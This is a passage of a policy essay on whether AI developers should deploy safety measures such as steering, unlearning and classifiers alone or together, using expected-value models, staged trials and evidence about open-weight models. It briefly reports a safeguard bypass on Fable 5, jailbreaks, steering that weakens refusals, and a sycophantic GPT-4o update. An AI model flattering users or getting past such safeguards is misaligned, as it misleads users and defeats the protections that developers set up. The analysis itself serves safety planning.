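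The choice of test can affect how well steering appears to compare with prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two models, using the same tasks and tests of language quality, ability, safety and reliability. Some activation-steering methods had beaten prompting on earlier, narrower benchmarks. In the new comparison, any of them that produced more of the intended behaviour than a well-written prompt also produced more side effects overall. Companies that each reported success on a different benchmark could have missed this.

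The comparison also weakens the case for deploying measures to learn about them, since one research team tested all 23 methods without putting any into a product. A commenter on Hornbein's essay recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that they should form their own views, which keeps their errors independent, but combine those views before making important decisions. Developers learn more from deployment than from research mainly when they need to know how real users or attackers will respond.

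Letting developers decide for themselves also does not guarantee variety in what they deploy. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who receive private evidence and can see what others have done. If one person keeps choosing the wrong action, another treats this as evidence in its favor and becomes more likely to choose it too. Developers might likewise copy a prominent competitor's classifier, in which case five deployments would provide little more information than one.

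Disagreement can have the opposite effect. *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) models two team members who disagree about how their project works. Each therefore has a reason to persuade the other, and works harder to do so because effort produces evidence. In the model, each benefits when the other does well, and the results change if one person's success hurts the other. Rival AI companies may fit the second case better, although all of them would gain if fewer attackers succeeded.

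The argument from variety is a good one for measures that others can see and examine. Competitors learn nothing from a hidden measure, such as the first version of Fable 5's safeguard on frontier model development. The measure must also be reversible, so that a developer that discovers a better one can switch.

### What waiting costs

A safety measure addresses an existing risk, so people remain exposed to that risk while developers discuss whether to deploy the measure. The discussion may well be slow. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that AI companies want to collaborate on preventing catastrophe but fear liability under competition law.

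The earlier example of five developers can also account for the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose that the gain of 1 or the loss of 4 builds up evenly over a year, and that waiting three months would reveal with certainty whether the measure is harmful. At the group's average estimate of a 0.76 probability that the measure is beneficial, deploying for the whole year is worth −0.20, while waiting is worth 0.76 × 0.75 = +0.57. Waiting is better if the only alternative is an irreversible deployment.

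But suppose a developer deploys immediately and, if the measure proves harmful, notices and withdraws it after one month. The loss is then a twelfth of 4, and the expected value is 0.76 − 0.24 × 4/12 = +0.68, which is better than waiting. Deploying immediately remains better as long as the developer would withdraw a harmful measure within about 2.4 months. If withdrawal takes one month, even C and D, who opposed deployment in the original example, would rather deploy immediately, and only E would still prefer to wait.

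This calculation depends on the developer noticing the harm. Users complain when a guardrail blocks an innocent question, so the developer learns of that error quickly. If steering weakens refusals, the people who benefit have little reason to report it. If unlearning damages a model whose weights have been published, the developer may notice the damage but be unable to recall the copies.

One reply is that a developer can often avoid the existing risk by delaying the model rather than rushing the measure. Anthropic considered delaying Fable 5 before launching it with broad blocking. A developer can't delay a model that is already in public use, though it could still restrict access. Another reply is that developers could agree in advance to let any of them deploy measures that are easy to monitor and withdraw. This would avoid the delay while leaving decisions about other measures to the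 group. The risk of waiting is a strong reason to let developers act quickly on measures that are easy to monitor and withdraw, but it doesn't show that each developer should decide which measures qualify.

### Who controls the group

A group can also make worse decisions than its members would separately, because some members, such as a very cautious one with a veto, have more influence than their judgement deserves. In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) discusses online censorship, where one person's mistaken fear can suppress a harmless post. He suggests that voting after publication may be a sufficient check, since readers can penalise a bad post without anyone having to approve it first. The equivalent for a guardrail would be to let a developer deploy it and others object once they can see its effects.

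A member with a commercial stake could do more damage. Suppose one developer sells a safety classifier and persuades an industry body to recommend that type. Its competitors would have to buy the product or build something similar, even if another approach suited their models better. A large developer might also favour testing that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Either developer could defend its proposal on safety grounds, and the other members might struggle to tell whether it was sincere.

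Majority voting prevents a single cautious member from deciding the outcome for the group. It also limits the influence of a single member with a commercial interest, unless that member controls what the group votes on or the others depend on it for technical advice. It offers little protection when most members share a commercial bias against guardrails. In that case, a developer that wants a stricter guardrail needs the freedom to deploy it alone.

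The same freedom would let a self-interested developer deploy a bad measure without having to persuade anyone. If the harm falls only on its own users and they notice it, some can leave for a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to correct the mistake. People who aren't its customers can't pressure it this way.

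## The case for common tests, notice and gradual release

Developers A and E could agree on how to test a safety measure and how to act on the results, even if they never agree on whether it is harmless. They would settle the procedure before anyone knew which measure it would apply to next. A developer that followed it could deploy a measure that most of its rivals would have voted against. If the measure failed, the developer would have to stop using it, even if it remained confident in the measure.

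The version described here combines common practice in releasing software with two schemes that researchers have proposed for other problems in AI safety.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose developer A wants to steer its model to be more cautious about hacking. Developer A first records how easily it could withdraw the measure and how many people it could affect. Steering on A's own servers is easy to switch off, so A can move through the remaining steps quickly. A developer planning to publish the weights of a model altered by unlearning would need a stricter test and a trial on its own servers first, because it could not limit published weights to a small share of users.

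A then runs a side-effect test that all five developers have agreed on. One candidate is SteerScope, a set of 15 measurements that Yang and colleagues used to compare steering methods. Besides the intended effect, it covers fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It also tests each adjustable method at several strengths. Side effects generally grew with strength, so a developer that tested a gentle setting and deployed a strong one would understate the harm.

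Yang and colleagues repeated some of the tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller of their two models, steering with a simple difference of averages lowered fluency, scored from 0 to 2, by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages, although the intended effect was almost the same. A test in English alone would have shown less than half of the damage seen in the other languages. SteerScope isn't ready to be a common test, because Yang and colleagues tried it only on two small models from one family and built it for steering rather than for unlearning or guardrails.

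Next, A notifies the other developers, sends them its results and gives them perhaps two weeks to comment. They can't veto the measure, but one of them may notice that A never tested it in Korean. A also tells its users what is changing and which harmless requests might get worse responses.

A now applies the steering to a random 1% of use and compares the results with the other 99%. Before the trial starts, A writes down what would end it, such as a two-percentage-point rise in the share of harmless security questions that the model refuses. If A chose the limit afterwards, it could excuse almost any result. When the trial ends, A publishes the results even if the measure failed, so that B doesn't make the same mistake.

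The procedure also needs an exception for emergencies. If attackers find a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, and A has a guardrail that blocks it, A shouldn't wait for a month-long trial before deploying it. A could deploy the guardrail to everyone at once, but permission to do so would expire after perhaps six weeks unless the guardrail had passed the normal trial. An outside reviewer would later check whether the emergency was real.

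Urgent work can go wrong because of a supporting change that seems harmless. In December 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, began raising a limit in its systems to shield customers from a critical software vulnerability. It released that change gradually. But an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, and engineers turned the tool off through a system that doesn't release changes gradually. This triggered a bug in older software. The resulting outage lasted 25 minutes before Cloudflare reversed the change, according to the news site Cyber Daily. Cloudflare has since built a system that makes gradual release, monitoring and automatic reversal the default for such changes. An emergency exception for AI developers should cover only the measure that addresses the emergency, not the other changes engineers make to get it running.

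Even routine security updates can do serious harm. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024) describes a routine update that was meant to gather data on new attack techniques but crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*.

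### When a trial is worth running

In the earlier example, deploying a measure gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 4 if it is harmful. Suppose A tries the measure on 1% of use. If the measure is harmful, the trial reveals this with probability d, and A withdraws the measure after losing only 1% of 4, or 0.04. With probability 1 − d the trial reveals nothing, A extends the measure to everyone, and the full loss of 4 follows. Suppose also that there are no false alarms, so that a harmless measure always goes on to gain 1. If q is the chance that the measure is harmless, the expected value of this plan is

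q − (1 − q)(0.04d + 4(1 − d)) = q − (1 − q)(4 − 3.96d).

Holding back is worth zero, so the trial pays if this value is positive. Dividing by 1 − q and rearranging gives the condition

d > (4 − q/(1 − q))/3.96.

The table applies it to the five developers. The last column assumes that the trial would reveal a harmful measure 80% of the time.

| Developer | Chance that the measure is harmless (q) | Value of deploying to everyone at once | Detection chance (d) above which a trial beats holding back | Value of a trial with d = 80% |
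|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +0.75 | any | +0.91 |
| B | 0.90 | +0.50 | any | +0.82 |
| C | 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% | +0.54 |
| D | 0.70 | −0.50 | 42% | +0.45 |
| E | 0.50 | −1.50 | 76% | +0.08 |
| Group average | 0.76 | −0.20 | 21% | +0.56 |

By the group's average estimate, full deployment isn't worth the risk, but a trial is worth running even if it would miss more than three-quarters of harmful measures. A and B also gain from the trial, because it might save them from a mistake they consider unlikely.

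The thresholds depend on how much a clean trial raises a developer's estimate. The trial is worth running if a clean result would raise that estimate to slightly above 0.80, the level at which full deployment becomes worthwhile. With d at 76%, a clean result raises E's estimate from 0.50 to about 0.81.

So the five developers only have to agree on whether the trial is good enough, not on whether the measure is harmless. If they all accept that d is above 76%, they should all support the trial. They can also investigate d directly, for example by planting a known fault, such as a weakened refusal, in a test copy of the system and counting how often the monitoring detects it.

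Planted faults measure only how well the trial detects the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. E's estimate may be low because it fears a harm that no trial would show, in which case developers who disagreed about the measure would now disagree about d. Differences in values also remain. At the same estimate of 0.76, a developer that put the loss at 8 instead of 4 would want d to be above 61%, not 21%.

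### Missed harms, false alarms and delay

Developers seldom publish enough about their trials for anyone to estimate d. Three cases suggest that d can be low, but they involved ordinary product changes and faults rather than safety measures.

The first is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that offline tests had generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial tracked ratings, preferences and usage. People often approve of an answer that agrees with them, so d was close to zero for this harm, and a longer trial with the same measurements would have been no better. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong.

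Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off before its launch, but the company gave more weight to the good metrics. It has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the metrics look good. A procedure with purely numerical stopping rules would repeat this mistake, so experienced testers should be able to extend a trial.

In August 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic began degrading about 0.8% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model, close to the share that a 1% trial would affect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. An unrelated change then spread the fault to 16% of requests in the worst hour, and Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days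 after the fault began. Problems should be easier to detect in a deliberate trial, because the developer knows which requests the measure affects and can compare them with the rest. But the privacy rules that kept Anthropic's engineers from reading many of the affected conversations would also hamper a trial.

The third case shows that a long test can be too narrow. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep its answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company reversed the change four days after release. Two other faulty changes had affected different users on different schedules, so the complaints looked like a general decline. A developer that tries several measures at once would also struggle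 to trace complaints to a particular measure unless it tested each one on a separate group of users. Anthropic now promises broader tests, waiting periods and gradual release for any change that could make the model less capable.

A large company usually has enough users to detect a harmful side effect, but the difficulty is that someone has to think of measuring it. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the share of correct answers from 70% to 67%. By a standard statistical calculation, scoring about 3,000 answers with the measure and 3,000 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

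False alarms make a trial less attractive because they can end a harmless measure. If this happens with probability f, the expected gain falls from q to q(1 − 0.99f). With f at 5%, the detection chance that E requires rises only from 76% to 77%, so E would still accept the trial just described. But a broad test can raise false alarms much more often. With 15 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 54% chance of at least one. Even if the test still detected 80% of harmful measures, A would then do better to deploy without a trial, and E would do better to hold back. Developers can avoid this by setting the limits for all the measurements together and by repeating a failed measurement before they stop.

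Some harms appear too late for any reasonable trial to detect. For example, attackers may need months to find a weakness that steering has created. If a trial detects 90% of the harms that appear quickly but misses the third of harmful measures that do their damage slowly, d is only 60%. That satisfies C and D but not E. Monitoring after the trial helps, because a developer that later notices the harm can prevent part of it. If monitoring halved the loss from a harmful measure that had passed its trial, E would need a detection chance of only 51%.

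A trial also provides little evidence about whether a measure stops attackers. An attacker blocked in the trial can open another account, which will probably be among the unprotected 99%. And attackers won't report weakened refusals, so the developer has to test the trial version with its own dangerous prompts.

Delay matters most for A and B, who would otherwise deploy immediately, but it also affects the group. In the earlier example of gains and losses spread over a year, immediate deployment with withdrawal after a month was worth +0.68 at the group's estimate. A one-month trial that is certain to detect the harm is worth slightly more, about +0.70, but a trial longer than about 38 days is worth less than immediate deployment. Gradual release may not be worth the wait when full use would reveal a harm much faster than a small trial and the developer can withdraw the measure quickly.

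### Two schemes to adapt

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a procedure for companies that develop the most capable AI models. The companies or outside auditors test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones. The other developers are notified and also pause similar work. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds precautions. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

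The proposal has four versions. Pausing could be voluntary, with companies publishing their test results and facing public pressure. Companies could sign a contract that commits them to pausing and penalizes them for breaking it. They could all hire the same auditor, which would test their models, notify the other companies when a model fails and decide when work may resume. Or a law could require the tests and pauses, and a regulator would oversee them. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible, though they want legal requirements eventually. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the benefits they expect.

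Developers can't apply this scheme to safety measures unchanged, because pausing work on a dangerous model is cautious, but withdrawing a safety measure may not be. If A's steering measure failed a test and the other four companies automatically withdrew similar measures, all five would again face the risk those measures addressed. Because side effects differ between models, B should repeat the test on its own model and withdraw its measure only if it finds the same harm. A should keep its previous safeguard ready in case it has to withdraw the new one.

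The test also has to be much quicker and easier to run. Alaga and Schuett intend a pause to be a rare and drastic step, but companies adjust their guardrails often, and a laborious procedure would discourage them from fixing small problems.

The shared auditor is the part that transfers best. It could hold the common test, receive notices and compare trials without requiring rivals to show one another their systems. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that leading AI companies should test for dangerous capabilities, but having companies scrutinise one another was among the least popular ideas. An auditor might also ease concerns about competition law, which Alaga and Schuett regard as a serious obstacle to direct agreements.

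While coordinated pausing is meant to prevent harm, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) addresses what happens when prevention fails. Mengesha argues that companies and governments would currently have to work out a joint response during a crisis, and proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file if-then plans for each one. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps between the plans.

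Mengesha argues that organisations that can't agree on how likely a harm is can still tell one another how they would respond to it. The trial calculation relies on the same point. If E knows that A will switch off the steering measure after a two-point rise in refused security questions, E doesn't have to persuade A that the measure is dangerous. As evidence, Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was.

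For safety measures, the plans would cover side effects instead of disasters, and developers would exchange them before a trial. Developer A could file a plan to turn off its steering within 24 hours and restore the earlier safeguard if the model began answering more of the dangerous test prompts. The exchange could start among a few companies. Mengesha suggests that even a basic registry would be useful if it had a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

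Mengesha warns that organisations may file plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. One suggested remedy is a bond that an organisation forfeits if it fails to act when its own trigger is met. For an easily reversible safety measure, a rehearsal might be enough. Developer A could switch off the measure in a test copy of its system while the auditor timed it.

### Gaming, cost and attackers

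When a test decides whether a company may deploy something, the company has a reason to prepare for the test instead of reducing the harm. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some test data private and using longer tests that involve human judges. SteerScope's code is public, which helps outsiders check results but also lets developers adjust their steering until it scores well. A shared auditor could publish most of the test and keep some prompts secret.

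The tested system must also be the one the company deploys. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 outsiders examined differed from the one OpenAI released. One of their solutions is to compare digital fingerprints of the model's weights. That would work for unlearning but not for steering or an external guardrail, which leave the weights unchanged. The auditor would also need to record the steering direction, its strength and the guardrail's settings, or compare answers to secret prompts, as Alaga and Schuett also suggest.

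Companies could abuse the warnings too. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to slow its competitors, or that a lagging one might do so to catch up. Similarly, a company losing customers because of a guardrail might report alarming results so that its rivals would drop theirs. It would gain little if each rival checked its own model before withdrawing anything.

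The procedure would be harder for small developers than for large ones. Suppose a side effect occurs in one of every 100,000 requests, and the developer always recognises it. In a 1% trial, a company that handles 100 million requests during the trial period would almost certainly see the effect, while a company that handles one million would see it only about 10% of the time. If the smaller company used 10% of its traffic instead, its chance of seeing the effect would rise to 63%, while the detection chance needed at the group's estimate would rise only from 21% to 23%. A larger trial is therefore a reasonable choice for a small company, although it exposes a larger share of its users to a possible harm.

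The tests before the trial also cost money. To limit the expense, Yang and colleagues ran their more expensive tests on only 50 of the 500 concepts they studied. A shared auditor could run the common test for everyone and charge each company according to its revenue, but larger companies might resist paying for their competitors' tests. Mengesha observes that whoever prepares bears the costs while the benefits spread widely, which gives each company a reason to leave the work to others.

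Notice can also help attackers. If A announced that its steering had weakened refusals in Korean, someone would try harmful requests in Korean. For such sensitive information, Mengesha recommends different levels of access, controlled sharing or delayed publication. Users could learn that a measure is on trial and how to report a harmless question that the model refused. The other developers could learn which kinds of behaviour had changed, while only the auditor saw the prompts that got past the model's refusals. A could publish the remaining details after fixing the weakness. Until then, E would have to rely on the auditor's word for how many harms the trial could detect, and E's support for the trial depends on that number.

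## Whether the harm stays with one developer's users

In the standard example, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five careful developers would deploy a harmful measure. That is alarming if a single deployment harms everyone, but much less so if the harm stays with the deploying developer's own users, because most people will probably be using a model that hasn't changed. Other measures do little good unless nearly every developer adopts them.

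### Three patterns of harm and benefit

Suppose, as before, that a measure is worth −1 and each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring it, and that the five developers have equal shares of all users. If the measure harms only the deploying developer's users, each developer that deploys it harms a fifth of all users, so the share harmed is on average 5 × 1/5 × 16% = 16%. With ten developers, the share is still 10 × 1/10 × 16% = 16%. Extra developers make more mistakes, but each mistake affects fewer people, so the unilateralist's curse disappears.

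In their account of the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, as when any one of twenty countries could cool the whole planet. A classifier that irritates only developer A's customers doesn't meet that assumption, because developer B's decision to deploy a similar one affects different people. When a single deployment harms everyone, the assumption holds and the curse applies in full.

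In the remaining pattern, a good measure is worth +1 if all five developers adopt it and nothing otherwise. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly declining, so all five adopt it only 42% of the time. As with a veto, the most pessimistic developer decides the outcome. If four adopters are enough, the chance of losing the benefit falls from 58% to 18%.

| Pattern | Five developers decide separately | Ten developers decide separately | A majority vote binds all five |
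|---|---|---|---|
| Confined harm: average share of users who suffer | 16% | 16% | 3% |
| Harm to everyone from one deployment: chance that it happens | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| Benefit that needs every developer: chance of losing it | 58% | 82% | 3% |

A vote therefore reduces mistakes even when the harm stays with one developer's users, because five estimates contain more information than one, not because the most optimistic developer needs to be restrained. The developers could get the same information by sharing their test results and letting each company decide for itself.

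When a measure harms only the deploying developer's own users, a binding vote also has a drawback, because a wrong decision binds everyone. The chance that all five developers wrongly deploy the measure is 3% under the vote, compared with about one in ten thousand if they decide separately. This matters for a classifier that blocks harmless questions, because a blocked user can normally try another company's model. The vote still does less expected harm unless blocking everyone at once is more than about five times as bad as the five separate harms added together. That comparison assumes the measure has the same effect in every model, and the vote's advantage is smaller when effects differ.

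A developer also doesn't need the higher threshold for acting alone when a measure affects only its own users. If each of the five deployed such a measure only when its estimate was above 1.13, rather than whenever its estimate was positive, the share of users harmed by a measure worth −1 would fall from 16% to under 2%. But the share who went without a measure worth +1 would rise from 16% to 55%.

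### Where real measures fit

A private classifier's false positives mostly harm the developer's own users. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These extra false positives affect Anthropic's customers but not people who use a competitor's model.

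Some side effects of activation steering, such as less fluent answers, harm only the developer's own users. Steering that weakens refusals can also harm outsiders, because the model may then help an attacker. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so a single developer's mistake may be enough. The mistake adds little harm, however, if another available model would already have given the same help.

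Harm to outsiders doesn't always produce the curse. If attackers never switched models, weakened refusals at one of the five companies would cause about a fifth as many attacks as weakened refusals at all five, and the expected number of attacks wouldn't rise with the number of developers. Outsiders would still have a strong claim to be consulted, since they can't protect themselves by switching chatbots.

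If a developer publishes weights that unlearning has damaged, the harm can spread beyond its own users. Other companies can build products on those weights, and their customers may not know which model they are using. But people who use the other four developers' models are still unaffected, and a company that finds the damage can build on another model.

Copying can also spread a harm from one developer's users to all users. Suppose a developer that would otherwise hold back copies the measure with probability c whenever at least one of the other four has deployed it on its own judgement. The average share of users harmed is then about 16% + 42% × c. This is 16% if developers never copy, 37% if they copy half the time, and 58% if they always copy.

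Shared standards make this kind of spread more likely. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has invited more companies to join. If the scale overrates the severity of some kind of jailbreak, every company that relies on it may block too much. Joint drafting should catch some errors that one company would miss, so a joint scale is less dangerous than one that other companies copy from Anthropic without checking.

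### Whether refused users go elsewhere

A guardrail's false positives may affect only one developer's users, but its benefit often depends on what other developers do. If developer A's model refuses to help an attacker and developer B's model provides the same help, the guardrail has inconvenienced A's legitimate users without keeping that help from the attacker.

Competition makes this worse. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theory benchmark, includes a scenario in which two companies each decide whether to enforce strict safeguards or quietly loosen them. If only one is strict, most malicious users move to the other, and the risk to the world stays high. The strict company also loses business, which is its worst outcome. Its best outcome is to loosen while the other stays strict. Each company does better by loosening, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both were strict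 than that both loosened. Developers in this prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable commitment more than better estimates.

The scenario is hypothetical and assumes that malicious users will move to another developer's model. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a paper on conversational AI and domestic abuse, similarly states that one provider's refusal does not stop people from generating the content elsewhere, since they can use several models at little or no cost. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many people switch or how good their substitute is.

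OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's material also referred to locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight model families.

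The campaign went ahead despite the refusal. It's unclear whether another model wrote the plan, because the wider effort had at least hundreds of staff who could have written it themselves. It's also unclear whether the refusal made a difference, since nobody knows what the campaign would have looked like with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported a growing number of malicious users who appeared to work with several models, but how often users switch models after a refusal can't be inferred from that.

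Legitimate users also switch models when guardrails block their work. The AI platform Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 when guardrails on commercial models blocked its analysis of an attack on its own systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Switching can therefore reduce a guardrail's harm as well as its benefit. People with the skill and hardware to run their own model can switch most easily, and they include both security teams and well-funded attackers.

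The Amazon report on Fable 5 led to a more direct test of what a substitute can do. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but it did at least test the specific behaviour that the new classifier blocks.

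Blocking that behaviour probably denies an attacker very little. The requests Fable 5 declines even go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks some harmless work because a wide safety margin makes the classifier less likely to miss requests that only Fable 5 could fulfil. The margin's benefit therefore depends on how often it catches those requests, and a test that uses requests other models could also fulfil can't measure that.

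### How far open-weight models trail

If every company with a hosted model agreed to block the same dangerous requests, attackers could still download an open-weight model, so the benefit of the agreement would depend partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier on its general capability index by an average of four months since January. For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

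AISI tested two open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. The gap was larger in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse than a different model released seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

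Estimates of open-weight models' lag vary with the model and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the general gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. It adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may degrade the models and exaggerate the gap.

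These figures suggest that a guardrail on the most capable models can block access to a capability that no open-weight model yet offers. Only the developers whose models have that capability need to join, at least for some months. AISI describes the gap before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. After that, the guardrail protects less but still produces false positives, so developers have a reason to review it whenever a stronger open-weight model appears.

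The lag doesn't predict when today's best closed models will have an open equivalent. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July, and UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared it with the strongest US models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but far behind the leaders' 28.5. In tests on 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run any code it chose, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

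A weaker substitute can still be dangerous, because a model months behind the frontier can be capable enough for a particular crime. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't do, so some attackers might get more from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. In another test, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

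AISI also says that its findings don't extend beyond cyber capabilities. A lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber is therefore no reason to relax or tighten a biology classifier. To decide that, developers would need to test open-weight models on the relevant biological tasks.

### What data would settle the question

Developers need to know whom a side effect harms and whether a second deployment would add much to that harm. A developer can count its own classifier's false positives, but it would need reports from other companies to learn how many had copied the classifier and how many of those had tested it themselves. If a measure damages open weights, it helps to know how many products are built on them and what share of those products move to a repaired version. If a measure may have weakened a model's refusals, developers should try the same dangerous prompts on that model and on other available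 models. If the weakened model gives help that no other model does, the harm is likely to extend beyond its developer's users.

Substitution is harder to observe, because a developer usually sees only that a refused user has stopped asking. OpenAI learned what happened to the campaign against Takaichi only because the user came back. Researchers could measure substitution better with a controlled trial, in which they divide testers into three groups and give them all a safe task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. One group would use the best model without the guardrail, another would use that model with the guardrail and any other models they liked, and the last would use no AI.

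Suppose that 50% of testers succeed with the unguarded model, 40% succeed when the model has the guardrail but they can use any substitute, and 10% succeed without AI. AI then adds 40 percentage points to the success rate, and the guardrail removes 10 of them, or a quarter. In the earlier example of five developers, a harmless measure gained 1 and a harmful one lost 4. If the guardrail's only benefit is stopping attackers, and the gain of 1 assumed that attackers had no substitute, a developer that deploys it alone now gains only 0.25. It should then do so only if it is at least 94% sure that the guardrail is harmless, up from 80% before. Developer A, at 95%, would still narrowly favour deploying alone, but B, at 90%, would want the others to join first.

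## Whether side effects can be predicted before deployment

Developer A thinks a safety measure is 95% likely to be harmless, while developer E puts the chance at 50%. If someone could forecast the measure's side effects, the two might agree before either exposed users to it. Researchers have recently had some success forecasting the side effects of activation steering and unlearning, though only on open models with at most 12 billion parameters.

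### Mapping what steering changes

Ong and colleagues measured side effects before trying to forecast them. They studied 67 behaviours, ranging from empathy to strictness in refusing, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they built a steering direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept only the directions that changed the intended behaviour when used for steering, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

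Each model answered 96 prompts at five steering strengths, four times at each strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. The average slope over all prompts is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, written M_ij. The cross-effect matrix contains these effects, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored behaviour.

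Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were modest, with a median significant effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, but the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the effects don't come from simply disturbing the model.

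Some of the largest side effects came from steering that a safety team might well choose. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly when it declined a request, its score for offering unrequested suggestions rose by 1.09. Steering it to add security protections to code raised the same score by 0.92. Other directions had far fewer side effects. For example, steering the model towards detecting harmful intent affected 9 other behaviours, compared with 36 for steering towards initiative.

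Ong and colleagues limited the steering strengths to a range in which the text stayed coherent. So a developer that reads a few steered answers and finds them fluent has learned little about side effects.

### Why similarity between directions is a poor guide

A developer can quickly look for side effects by comparing steering directions, usually by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the directions for concision and refusal are nearly perpendicular, the developer might assume that steering towards concision won't affect refusals.

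Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A, but side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs like these in 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, and for each such pair a symmetric score must get one of the two effects wrong.

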